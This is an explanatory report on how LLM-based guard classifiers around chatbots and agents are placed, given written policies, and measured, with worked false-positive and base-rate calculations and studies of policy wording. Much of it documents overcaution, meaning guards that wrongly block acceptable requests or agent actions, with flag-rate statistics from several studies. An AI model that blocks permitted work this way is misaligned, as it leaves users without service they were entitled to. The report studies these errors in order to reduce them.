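# Writing and tuning policies for LLM-based content classifiers: realistic tests and false-positive rates

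## What a guard decides and how its errors are counted

A guard is a classifier that reads a piece of text, or an action that an AI system is about to take, and decides whether it breaks a policy. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place guards around the main model because training that model to behave well does not prevent every violation. A guard may be a large language model (LLM) or a much smaller network that can only classify. Vendors also call it a guardrail model, a safety classifier or a content filter. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm made with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the job narrowly as reading the content, deciding whether it is safe and, if it is not, saying which rule it breaks.

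A guard's written policy sets out what its author wants it to flag and what to let through. Tuning a guard means changing that text, or the guard's settings or training, until its verdicts match what the author intended. "Prompt-tuning" here means editing the guard's instructions in ordinary language, which is how practitioners sometimes use the term. Machine-learning researchers also use it for training "soft prompts", strings of numbers that steer a model and that people can't read.

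### Where a guard sits and what a flag sets off

The simplest place for a guard is on the prompt. Blocking a prompt before the main model starts avoids generating an answer, though the check can often run alongside the model to hide the delay. A guard on the answer catches problems that a prompt guard cannot, such as an inappropriate picture generated from an innocent request. But it can make users wait, because the operator may have to hold the answer until the guard has checked it.

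An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, needs more than this. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a guard can check an agent: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. The tool call matters most for preventing damage, because a guard there can stop an action such as deleting a folder before it happens. A guard on the final output runs only afterwards. Each point has a separate setting, and an operator can leave one empty without noticing. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent's guard scans the user's input and the final output for violence, but not tool calls or tool responses. Those go unscanned whatever guard the underlying model has, because the agent's configuration overrides the model's.

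Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a guard another text to check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers. Fourteen did best on prompts and worst on reasoning, with answers in between. A guard's error rate on one of these texts is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on another, though a panel of three LLMs supplied most of the labels in that test.

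The operator decides what happens after a guard flags an item. The operator may only log the flag, or may warn the user, block the item, send it to a person for review, or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model handles the request. For some of its filters, Microsoft offers an annotate mode, which reports the flag and lets the content pass, and a filter mode, which reports the flag and removes the content. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a proposal for agents, changes the verdicts a guard can give. It argues that guards limited to yes or no can only escalate to the user when they cannot settle a case. Its own guard chooses between executing the action, asking and refusing.

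Guards also differ in when they act. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company checks images and video step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other settings, it releases the answer while a slower guard is still checking it, and can still intervene afterwards. A mistaken flag may do nothing more than add a log entry, or it may block an agent and lose the user an afternoon, so a false-positive rate means little to users without a description of what each flag does to them.

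### Built-in harm lists and written policies

Developers traditionally build a guard by gathering thousands of examples, having people label them under a policy, and training a classifier on the labeled examples. OpenAI points out that the policy is never part of the classifier's input. The classifier has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common, and changing the rule requires new labels and retraining. Many off-the-shelf guards are built this way and cover a fixed list of harms such as violence, hate and self-harm.

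A policy-following guard reads the written policy along with each item it judges, so editing the policy can change the next verdict without retraining. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. Some guards fall between the two designs and offer a list of harm categories to choose from. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one in which each request can specify which categories are active and set its own sensitivity from 0 to 1.

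The line between guards with fixed policies and guards that accept custom ones is less clear than product descriptions suggest. *LPG* (2026) classes ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard from Google, as a static model that cannot adapt to custom policies. Artificial Analysis ran the larger ShieldGemma 9B as a bring-your-own-policy guard, using a guideline that the firm wrote for the purpose. A guard can accept a policy as input and still not follow it. *SingGuard* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Guards trained on fixed labels tend to learn a shortcut from surface patterns to those labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. A buyer can test for this by changing one rule so that the correct verdict flips, then checking whether the guard's verdict flips too.

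### Four outcomes and the rates made from them

Every judgment falls into one of four cells. "Positive" means that the guard flags the item, and carries no approval.

| | Item violates the policy | Item is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Guard lets it through | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

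- False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- False-negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FPR is the probability that the guard will flag a user who has done nothing wrong. (Some sources give specificity instead, which is 1 − FPR.) Precision is the probability that a flag a reviewer receives is correct. People often confuse FPR with precision. FPR is calculated from only the acceptable items, which are one column of the table. Precision is calculated from the row of flagged items, which includes both acceptable items and violations, so it depends on how common violations were to begin with.

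F1 combines precision and recall, so it inherits that dependence, and it leaves out true negatives. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish guard on a public set in which 97% of the items concern crime. They calculated that a classifier that flags every input as crime, and never flags any other category, would flag all ordinary traffic but still score an F1 of 0.91 on this set, pooled over all categories.

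NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* recommends another single number, the "policy compliance rate", which is the share of test interactions that come out as the policy requires. This rate counts missed violations and mistaken refusals together, so it doesn't show how many of each occurred. In the worked example, the share of violations detected rises from 75% to about 99% as NVIDIA adds layers of guards. The results table reports delay and throughput, but not how many acceptable requests the guards refused.

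Most guards produce a score and flag any item that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable items. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) say that the two released versions of their small Polish guard differ only in the calibration of the crime threshold. Precision on real user prompts rose from 67% in the older version to 78% in the newer one, while recall on a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%. Which setting is better depends on the traffic and on how much harm each kind of error does. A guard that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the wording of the policy has to set the balance between the two kinds of error.

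The denominators of published rates also need checking. The 0.63% "false positive rate" that Wróbel and colleagues report for the newer version is its flagging rate multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong (2.83% × 22.35%). It therefore measures false flags as a share of all prompts, whereas the standard definition divides by acceptable prompts only. The difference is small when few prompts are violations. Their annotators labelled only the texts that at least one guard had flagged, which is enough to measure precision but not recall, because nobody checked the texts that every guard had let through. Reviewing only the flags in a log has the same limitation.

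For agents, the false-positive rate also depends on whether actions or whole runs are counted. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts whole runs and treats a run as flagged if any step is flagged. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, a run of 100 acceptable actions has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of at least one false flag, which can interrupt the job.

### A million actions

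The base rate, the share of all items that are violations before any guard looks at them, does more to determine precision than most people expect. Take 1,000,000 agent actions of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful actions and 999,000 acceptable ones. A guard with 90% recall flags 900 of the harmful actions and misses 100. The rest depends on the FPR:

| | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% |
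| --- | --- | --- |
| True flags | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 9,990 | 999 |
| All flags | 10,890 | 1,899 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

With an FPR of 1%, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. Cutting the FPR tenfold still leaves more false flags than true ones. Catching every harmful action would raise the precision of the guard in the left column to only 9.1%. For nine in ten flags to be correct at 90% recall, the guard can wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 acceptable actions. Accuracy is useless here because a guard that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, more often than the guard in either column.

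On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 acceptable actions, the same guard with the 1% FPR flags 450 of the harmful actions and 5 of the acceptable ones, for a precision of 99%.

The general formula, with b for the base rate, is

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, calculates precision for two systems at a base rate of 1%, and the result reverses its earlier comparison of them. A single detector reaches a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's FPR is 9.4 times as high. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) makes the same calculation for video-call fraud. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest calls has a precision of 47.6% when 1 call in 100 is an attack, 8.3% at 1 in 1,000 and 0.9% at 1 in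 10,000. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a detector ranks bad items above good ones, is the same in all three cases.

Precision varies just as much in real data. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and compared their verdicts with labels the team assigned by hand. On 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of them violations, precision was between 0.31 and 0.55. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own system had already labelled, 83.7% of them violations, precision was 0.87 or 0.88 for all four models.

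The second result does not show better behaviour, because the false-positive rate (FPR) depends on which acceptable posts are tested. For Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, the published precision and recall imply about 25 false flags among the 973 acceptable random posts, an FPR of roughly 2.6%. In the already labelled set, they imply about 120 false flags among only 163 acceptable posts, an FPR of around 74%. On a further 1,000 posts from verified organisations, the model raised no false flags. The model and policy were the same in all three tests, and only the posts changed. Bluesky's system had already labelled the acceptable posts in the second set, so they were almost bound to be borderline.

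An FPR should therefore be reported with a description of the acceptable items it was measured on, just as precision should be reported with a base rate. Ho and colleagues recommend measuring the FPR on traffic like the deployment's, or adjusting it to match, before putting it into the formula. They add that operators rarely know their base rate accurately and should report precision over a plausible range of base rates. Checking only high-stakes decisions can help, since attacks are less rare there and each flag matters more.

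### Three causes of an unwanted flag

A flag is a false positive only if the policy was intended to allow the item, so all these counts assume that somebody knows which items are acceptable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids "offensive language" but leaves open whether quoting such language for teaching is a violation. Suppose a history teacher quotes a slur from an old newspaper, the guard flags the message, and the reference label is "acceptable". The table records a false positive, which has three possible explanations.

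When a guard flags a teacher's message that quotes a slur, and the message is labelled acceptable, the error may lie in the guard, the policy or the label. If the policy has an exception for quotation in teaching, the guard misapplied it, and the fix is a more capable model, further training, or a layout that makes the exception harder to miss. If the policy's author didn't mean to catch teachers but wrote no exception, the guard applied the text correctly. Only an edit to the policy would help, because a stronger guard would make the same error more reliably. If the platform wants to ban all slurs, even quoted ones, and the annotator didn't know this, the flag was right and the label in the reference set needs correcting. Changing the policy to match the label would break a rule that worked.

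Raising the threshold might remove the flag in all three cases, but it would not fix what caused the flag, and it would also let some real violations through.

This diagnosis is fully possible only with a written policy. When a classifier has learned its rule from examples, there is no text to check the verdict against, so a misreading can't be distinguished from a badly drawn rule. Borrowed labels can also make error counts misleading. One of the public Polish datasets that Górski and colleagues used records whether moderators took action, not whether a text contains harmful language. A guard built to detect harmful language can therefore be marked wrong on that dataset when its verdict is correct.

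Reviewers in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) sorted problem cases in a similar way. When they found a test item unreasonable, they had to say whether the label was wrong, the policy did not fit the item, the case was ambiguous, or there was some other fault. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement between annotators. Mistakes in carrying out the task call for quality control, and ambiguous wording calls for a clearer policy. Rewording the policy cannot remove the third source, because people who understand a rule perfectly well may still disagree about what is harmful. They concede that this kind of disagreement is often hard to separate from ambiguity, since clarifying a vague rule usually means choosing someone's side. Somebody with authority over the policy then has to decide, and until then the item has no correct label and cannot count for or against the guard.

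Eight cases show attempts at these repairs. Four concern method: OpenAI's advice on writing a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, experiments comparing written rules with labelled precedents and with training, ways to build a test set and a policy together, and comparisons of guards on public benchmarks and on ordinary traffic. The other four concern guards in use: the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; a review of the flags in Claude Code sessions; Claude Fable 5's guard, which Anthropic launched with a broad scope and then narrowed; and the rerouting of requests in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

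## OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard: how to write a policy a model can apply

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview. Anyone can download, run or modify the weights. The model comes in two versions, 20b and 120b, which OpenAI says have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. The larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Both versions handle only text.

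The operator puts the policy in the system message and the item to classify in the user message. The model reasons through the policy in one output channel and gives its verdict in another, so the operator's software can use the verdict alone, and people can read the reasoning to debug the policy. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

OpenAI first developed this approach for its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard mainly when a harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, or when a developer has too few labelled examples to train one. The developer also has to be able to tolerate some delay.

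### What goes into a policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source safety group ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), recommends organising a policy like a moderation team's manual, with headings and clear categories, and not like an essay. It divides the policy into four parts:

- Instruction: what the model must do and how it must answer.
- Definitions: short explanations of the key terms.
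- Criteria: what violates the policy and what is safe, under separate headings.
- Examples: four to six short labelled items close to the boundary, from both sides of it.

The examples illustrate the rules here. Using labelled examples in place of rules is a different method.

In the guide's sample policies, each rule has an identifier, such as "H2.f", and the operator can require the model to return it with the verdict. This makes wrong flags easier to sort. If 40 out of 50 have the same identifier, that rule's wording is the obvious place to start. The cited rule may not be the cause, though, because OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

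OpenAI and ROOST want the policy to spell out the exact output format near the top and again just before the examples. The simplest format is a single character, 0 or 1. A longer one adds the rule identifier, and the longest also adds a rationale of a sentence or two. OpenAI claims that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no figures.

gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't always follow the output format a policy specifies. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) used gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to stop developers from pasting passwords and confidential data into coding agents. Only 89.9% of its 927 answers on the final test were valid JSON, the structured format the policy required, and the team's software had to extract the verdict from the rest. Their system blocks a prompt whenever it can't find a recognisable verdict, so a formatting error can cause a false positive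 even if the model judged the prompt correctly.

The guide also warns that words such as "generally" and "usually" raise the risk of false positives and confusion. A rule that agents "generally" may not discuss prices implies exceptions without identifying them, so the model has to guess. The policy's author should write each exception as a condition. For cases the author cannot settle in advance, the guide recommends an escalation path, which is a verdict that sends the item to a person. This is especially useful, according to the guide, where regions or languages differ.

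The policy should also state which rule wins when two conflict, and which violation takes priority when an item breaks several. This advice addresses a serious weakness in the model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b listed exactly the right rules in 38.6% of cases. When the team added rules that waived or tightened other rules, its score fell to 2.0%. The score of GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. The harder policies were also longer, at about 29 rules, so the interactions between rules may not explain the whole drop. Exact match is also a harsh measure when the average conversation breaks about six rules.

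The same model recovered to 42.3% on the harder policies when Zhang and colleagues had it judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for each question. That suggests putting an exception next to the rule it modifies, or splitting a complicated policy into several calls. But false flags add up over calls, as they do over an agent's actions. If any one flag blocks the item, 29 independent calls with an FPR of 0.5% each have a combined FPR of 13.5%.

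### How long the policy should be

The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 English words) as the best length for a policy, but says the model can still give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000 tokens. For a long policy with several categories, it recommends compressing each category's policy to 300–600 tokens. The model can apply several policies from one prompt, but OpenAI found that each added policy causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

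These figures are weak evidence. OpenAI attributes the range to "early testing", but the guide contains no experiment to support it. It doesn't describe a test set, report accuracy at different policy lengths, or estimate how much accuracy drops with extra policies. The recommendation that readers experiment for themselves is probably the most reliable part of the advice.

Later results suggest that the range is not a hard limit. Park and colleagues used a policy of about 1,200 tokens, twice the suggested maximum, and the classifier caught 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped, with an FPR of 3.0%. With a one-line instruction instead, it caught only 60.1%. With irrelevant encyclopedia text as long as the policy, it caught 59.2% and the FPR rose to 13.8%, so extra length helped only when it carried information about the decision. The study did not test a compressed version of the policy,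 so a shorter one might have done as well.

Training also matters. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained specifically on user-defined policies. Its 8-billion-parameter version reached 88.4% accuracy on policies with 51 to 100 rules. The test used different items for short and long policies, so the result shows that a guard can handle long policies but not how length affects its accuracy.

### A refund policy in two drafts

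The following example is an illustration written for this purpose, and nobody has tested it on a model. A shoe shop uses an AI agent for customer support. Only the billing team may approve refunds, so the shop wants a guard to check each reply and stop any that promises one. The first draft reads:

> Check replies from our support agent. The agent should generally not promise refunds. Flag replies that promise a refund or suggest that the customer will get money back. Use common sense.

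A person who knows the shop would probably apply this well. A guard that applies the text as written could flag all five of these acceptable replies:

| Acceptable reply | Why the first draft may catch it | Repair in the second draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We refund unused shoes that come back within 30 days." | It suggests that customers get money back, and the draft does not separate general terms from a promise. | "Promise" now means a statement about this customer; RP0.a allows general terms. |
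| "I can't promise a refund. The billing team will decide." | It mentions promising a refund, and the draft never says that declining is fine. | RP0.b |
| "Your €42 refund went through on 3 March." | It says that the customer is getting money back. | RP0.c, with the order record attached |
| "My colleague told you we'd refund you. I'm sorry, but I can't confirm that." | It repeats a promise. | RP0.d |
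| "I cancelled the order before payment, so we won't charge your card." | It sounds like money back. | A definition of "refund", and RP0.e |

The second draft:

> REFUND PROMISES (RP)
>
> INSTRUCTIONS
>
> Classify the support agent's latest reply. Use the earlier conversation and the attached order record only as context. Return exactly one JSON object with a label (VIOLATES, SAFE or REVIEW) and a rule, and nothing else.
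>
> DEFINITIONS
>
> - Refund: money returned to a customer who has already paid. Replacements, repairs, vouchers and charges cancelled before payment are not refunds.
> - Promise: a statement that this customer will receive a refund, even if the customer must do something first.
> - Approved refund: a refund that the attached order record marks as approved or paid.
>
> VIOLATES
>
> - RP1.a: The agent promises a refund, and the attached order record shows no approved refund.
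> - RP1.b: As RP1.a, but the agent conveys the promise without the word "refund".
> - RP1.c: The agent states a larger amount or an earlier date than the attached order record shows for an approved refund.
>
> SAFE
>
> - RP0.a: The agent explains the published refund terms without promising this customer a refund.
> - RP0.b: The agent declines to promise a refund or says who will decide.
> - RP0.c: The agent correctly reports an approved refund.
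> - RP0.d: The agent repeats someone else's promise without confirming it.
> - RP0.e: The agent offers something that is not a refund, or the reply does not concern refunds.
>
> REVIEW
>
> - RP2.a: The agent promises or reports a refund, and there is no attached order record.
>
> PRECEDENCE
>
> If several rules apply, RP1 overrides RP2, and RP2 overrides RP0.
>
> OUTPUT
>
> Return only the JSON object, as in the examples.
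>
> EXAMPLES
>
> In the first four, the order record shows no approved refund.
>
> - "Send the shoes back by Friday and I'll refund you." `{"label": "VIOLATES", "rule": "RP1.a"}`
> - "Don't worry, you won't be out of pocket." `{"label": "VIOLATES", "rule": "RP1.b"}`
> - "We refund unused shoes that come back within 30 days." `{"label": "SAFE", "rule": "RP0.a"}`
> - "I can't promise a refund. The billing team will decide." `{"label": "SAFE", "rule": "RP0.b"}`
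> - "Your €42 refund went through on 3 March." The order record shows this payment. `{"label": "SAFE", "rule": "RP0.c"}`
> - The same reply with no order record. `{"label": "REVIEW", "rule": "RP2.a"}`

This policy is roughly 600 tokens long, the top of the suggested range. Two of its examples mention returning shoes and getting a refund, and differ only in whether the agent commits the shop to refunding this particular customer. A pair like that gives the model more information about the boundary than two obvious cases would.

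The reply about the €42 refund doesn't show whether billing approved the payment, so the operator has to give the guard the order record as well as reword the policy. Leaving vouchers out of the definition was a business decision that another shop might make differently. The policy doesn't cover an agent that misstates the refund terms, which would need a separate rule.

Even strong models can misclassify replies that decline or repeat a promise. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who made a claim or whether the speaker denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or negated it. The only way to find out whether RP0.b and RP0.d prevent these errors is to test the draft on labelled replies and revise it.

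### Spelling out what is allowed

Policy writers tend to describe prohibitions in detail and leave permission to be inferred. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced six policies for gpt-oss-safeguard that also state what is allowed. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI drew on advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. It argues that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, and that overly broad filtering is one of the results.

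The policy on dangerous activities begins its criteria with five kinds of allowed content: media literacy, explanations of why something is dangerous, refusals, news without details a reader could copy, and safety advice. Each has an identifier and at least one example. The three forbidden groups contain four, six and five kinds, so the policy covers allowed content in about as much detail as each forbidden group.

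Some of the policy's labelled examples differ by only a few words. A teenager may ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but the same question is a violation if they add that it is for a viral challenge. A filter that matched only the drug's name would treat both questions the same way. Instructions for piercing an ear at home are forbidden even when they include safety advice.

The guide's sample spam policy lists seven kinds of acceptable message and ten kinds of spam. One of the acceptable messages is "HeLLo CLICK here FAST.", filed under low-quality formatting. Many readers would call that spam, which is a good reason to list it explicitly as acceptable.

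Neither sample fully follows the guide's own advice. Both require a verdict of VALID or INVALID and later require category labels, without specifying which to return. Under the spam policy, the model should lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but the levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4, so an unclear case at level 2 drops to level 1, which does not exist. The dangerous-activities policy runs to more than 800 words, well over 600 tokens. OpenAI calls the pack a starting point for developers to adapt, and its announcement gives no error rates.

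### OpenAI's results and the filter in front

OpenAI tested the two models against the gpt-oss models it had made them from, Safety Reasoner, and gpt-5-thinking, its much larger general reasoning model at the time.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
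| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI measured multi-policy accuracy with an internal test in which each prompt contained several policies. An answer counted as correct only if the model got the verdict right under all of them, so a score of 46.3% understates accuracy on individual policies. If each prompt had held five policies and errors were independent, that score would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy, and with ten policies to about 93%. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models. The larger safeguard model scored almost 14 percentage points higher than gpt-oss-120b, which shows that training on policies helped.

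The models' scores differ much less on the two public sets. The 2022 moderation set comes from OpenAI's earlier research, and ToxicChat consists of queries that users sent to an open-source chatbot. On ToxicChat, the smaller safeguard model did slightly better than the larger one, and both trailed gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI reports only F1 for these sets, so an operator can't work out how many acceptable messages the models would flag.

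OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform it, so a team with a stable policy and a large archive of decisions may do better to train its own classifier. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

To save computing time, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier that picks out content that might be relevant to subjects such as biology and self-harm. Safety Reasoner then judges only that content. The operator sets the classifier for high recall, because anything it misses never reaches Safety Reasoner. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage, since they only use some extra computing time as long as Safety Reasoner clears them.

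Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are violations, and that the filter passes on 98% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable messages. The second guard then reads 50,930 messages, about one in twenty. If it catches 90% of the violations that reach it, the system catches 882 of the 1,000, or 88.2%. The second guard's FPR will probably be high on the acceptable messages it receives, because they resemble violations. Even if that FPR is 10%, the guard would wrongly flag only 4,995 of the 999,000 acceptable messages, an overall FPR of 0.5%. Testing the second guard alone would overstate the system's recall, because the test would ignore the violations that the filter dropped. It would also overstate the system's FPR if the test used only messages that the filter had passed on.

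### How much wording and format change the verdict

Two policies can follow all of this advice and mean the same thing but still produce different results. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify with 2,115 labelled playlist requests. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, the same moderation policies in several styles. The model was most accurate with a structured version that used bullet points and least accurate with a wordy one. Switching between plain text and formats such as JSON also changed its accuracy.

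Palla and colleagues also found that two versions with nearly equal accuracy gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, which matters more for tuning than the ranking of styles. The version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and the concise version scored 78.97%, a difference well within chance. A team that watched only average accuracy would see no change after such an edit, even though some users' requests that used to pass would now be blocked. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a history of every prompt change and the reason for it.

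They also expanded the policies in stages, from one-line descriptions to full guidelines with more facts and examples. Accuracy rose on average, though not in every category. Together with the poor result for the wordy version, this suggests that a longer policy improves accuracy when the extra text adds substance and reduces it when the text is padding, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' test with irrelevant text. Style affected larger models too, but less.

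However, their rewrites were not strictly equivalent. For example, the concise hate-speech policy changes "praising, supporting, or calling for violence" to "endorsing or advocating violence", so a small change in meaning could explain some of the differences.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) controlled for this. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, default rule and three other features. The team also repeated identical prompts to measure how often a model changed its verdict. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 6.8% of comparisons, which accounted for most of its apparent sensitivity to wording.

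The other three small models tested did react to wording. Moving exceptions from the rules they qualified to a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, beyond the random changes. Rearranging sentence structure had the largest effect on Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, showed no changes beyond the random ones. These were general models judging records of agents' actions, so dedicated guard models may behave differently.

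Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, so a document header that a company pastes in with its policy could raise the false-positive rate. Deliberately more lenient wording changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. This may conflict with the guide's claim that hedging words cause false positives, though making a policy more lenient on purpose is different from using words like "usually" throughout it. Neither source tests the claim directly.

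A policy's format can also change the balance between missed prompts and false positives. When Park and colleagues rewrote their prose policy as JSON with the same content, the share of sensitive prompts caught fell from 96.5% to 92.7%, and the FPR fell from 3.0% to 1.3%. They conclude that prose works better, which is reasonable for a system where leaking a password does more harm than interrupting a developer. But if only 1% of prompts were sensitive, precision would be about 25% with the prose policy and 42% with the JSON one, so an operator whose reviewers have more false flags than they can handle might prefer JSON.

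The effect of a policy also depends on the model that applies it. With the same prose policy, Llama 3.1 8B, an older general model, caught 64.1% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flagged 14.7% of the acceptable ones. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same instruction and the same items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the acceptable items, while OLMo-2-7B, another small model, flagged 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. A team that replaces the model behind its guard has to measure both error rates again, even if the policy hasn't changed.

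## Written rules, labelled precedents or training: experiments on how to convey a policy

An operator can change what a guard flags by rewording the policy, by showing the guard precedents (earlier items with the moderators' decisions), or by training it on labelled items.

Written rules alone were already useful in 2024. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) gave written policies to PaLM 2, then Google's language model, without training it further. In tests where half the comments were violations, the model with the best prompt agreed with human raters on 90% to 99% of comments, depending on the policy. On a live review queue, the model used one prompt covering more than 20 policies. It caught 95.1% of violations and allowed Google to decide 41.5% of the queue automatically.

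### Rules against examples on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues compared written rules with example posts on their 4,000 Bluesky posts. The set includes random posts, already labelled posts, posts from verified organisations, and 1,000 posts that resemble labelled ones but that Bluesky's system had not labelled. No professional moderators took part; two team members independently labelled every post, and a third settled most disagreements.

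Every prompt contained 242 words of label definitions, covering nine kinds of harm, a category for other unsafe content and a "safe" label. In the written-rules condition, the team added Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes, or both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the team reconstructed the detailed rules from Bluesky's transparency report and the documentation of Hive, the image classifier Bluesky uses.

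The detailed rules helped most, roughly halving the share of posts the models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. Some of these rules are exceptions. For example, the definition of "rude" covers crude language "without constructive purpose", but the detailed rules exempt swearing about an object or a situation.

In the other condition, the models saw ten posts for each kind of harm that Bluesky had labelled, plus ten safe posts. The label definitions stayed in the prompt, so this was not a test of examples without rules. The team chose the examples at random, by how typical they were of their label ("prototypical"), or by how closely they resembled the post under review ("contextual"). Prototypical examples worked best. These are the results on random posts:

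| Model | Full written policy: precision / recall / F1 | Prototypical examples: precision / recall / F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

F1 doesn't show most of what changed when examples were added. Gemma 4 caught more violations, but its false-positive rate roughly doubled to about 5%, while Gemini's stayed near 1.4%. Gemma's gain in recall is uncertain, because only about 25 of the random posts were violations and the gain comes from six or seven of them.

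Weaker models did much worse. Across the ten models tested with examples, the average false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with contextual examples. Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of random posts when it had Bluesky's written policy, 23.1% with prototypical examples and 49.2% with contextual examples. With contextual examples, it also flagged 30.9% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which were violations. The label "rude" accounted for 43% of false positives in the conditions with examples.

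Of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Gemma 4 classified 27 as safe under the written policy but flagged them when given prototypical examples. The human labels matched the written-policy verdict in 22 of those cases. Many involved mild profanity or political argument, which the written exceptions cover directly. An example can show that one post containing profanity is acceptable, but the model still has to infer why.

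### Why the most similar examples did worst

The most relevant precedents produced the most false flags, probably partly because the safe examples came from news outlets, universities and other verified organisations. A harmless post full of swearing would resemble many of the violations in the prompt and none of the safe examples. Some of the violations may also have had the wrong label. The examples were labelled with Bluesky's past decisions, and the team judged 16.3% of the posts in its already labelled set to be acceptable. For the open-weight models, the examples did not all fit into one prompt, so the team split each judgment into three calls and flagged the post if any call did, which raises the FPR.

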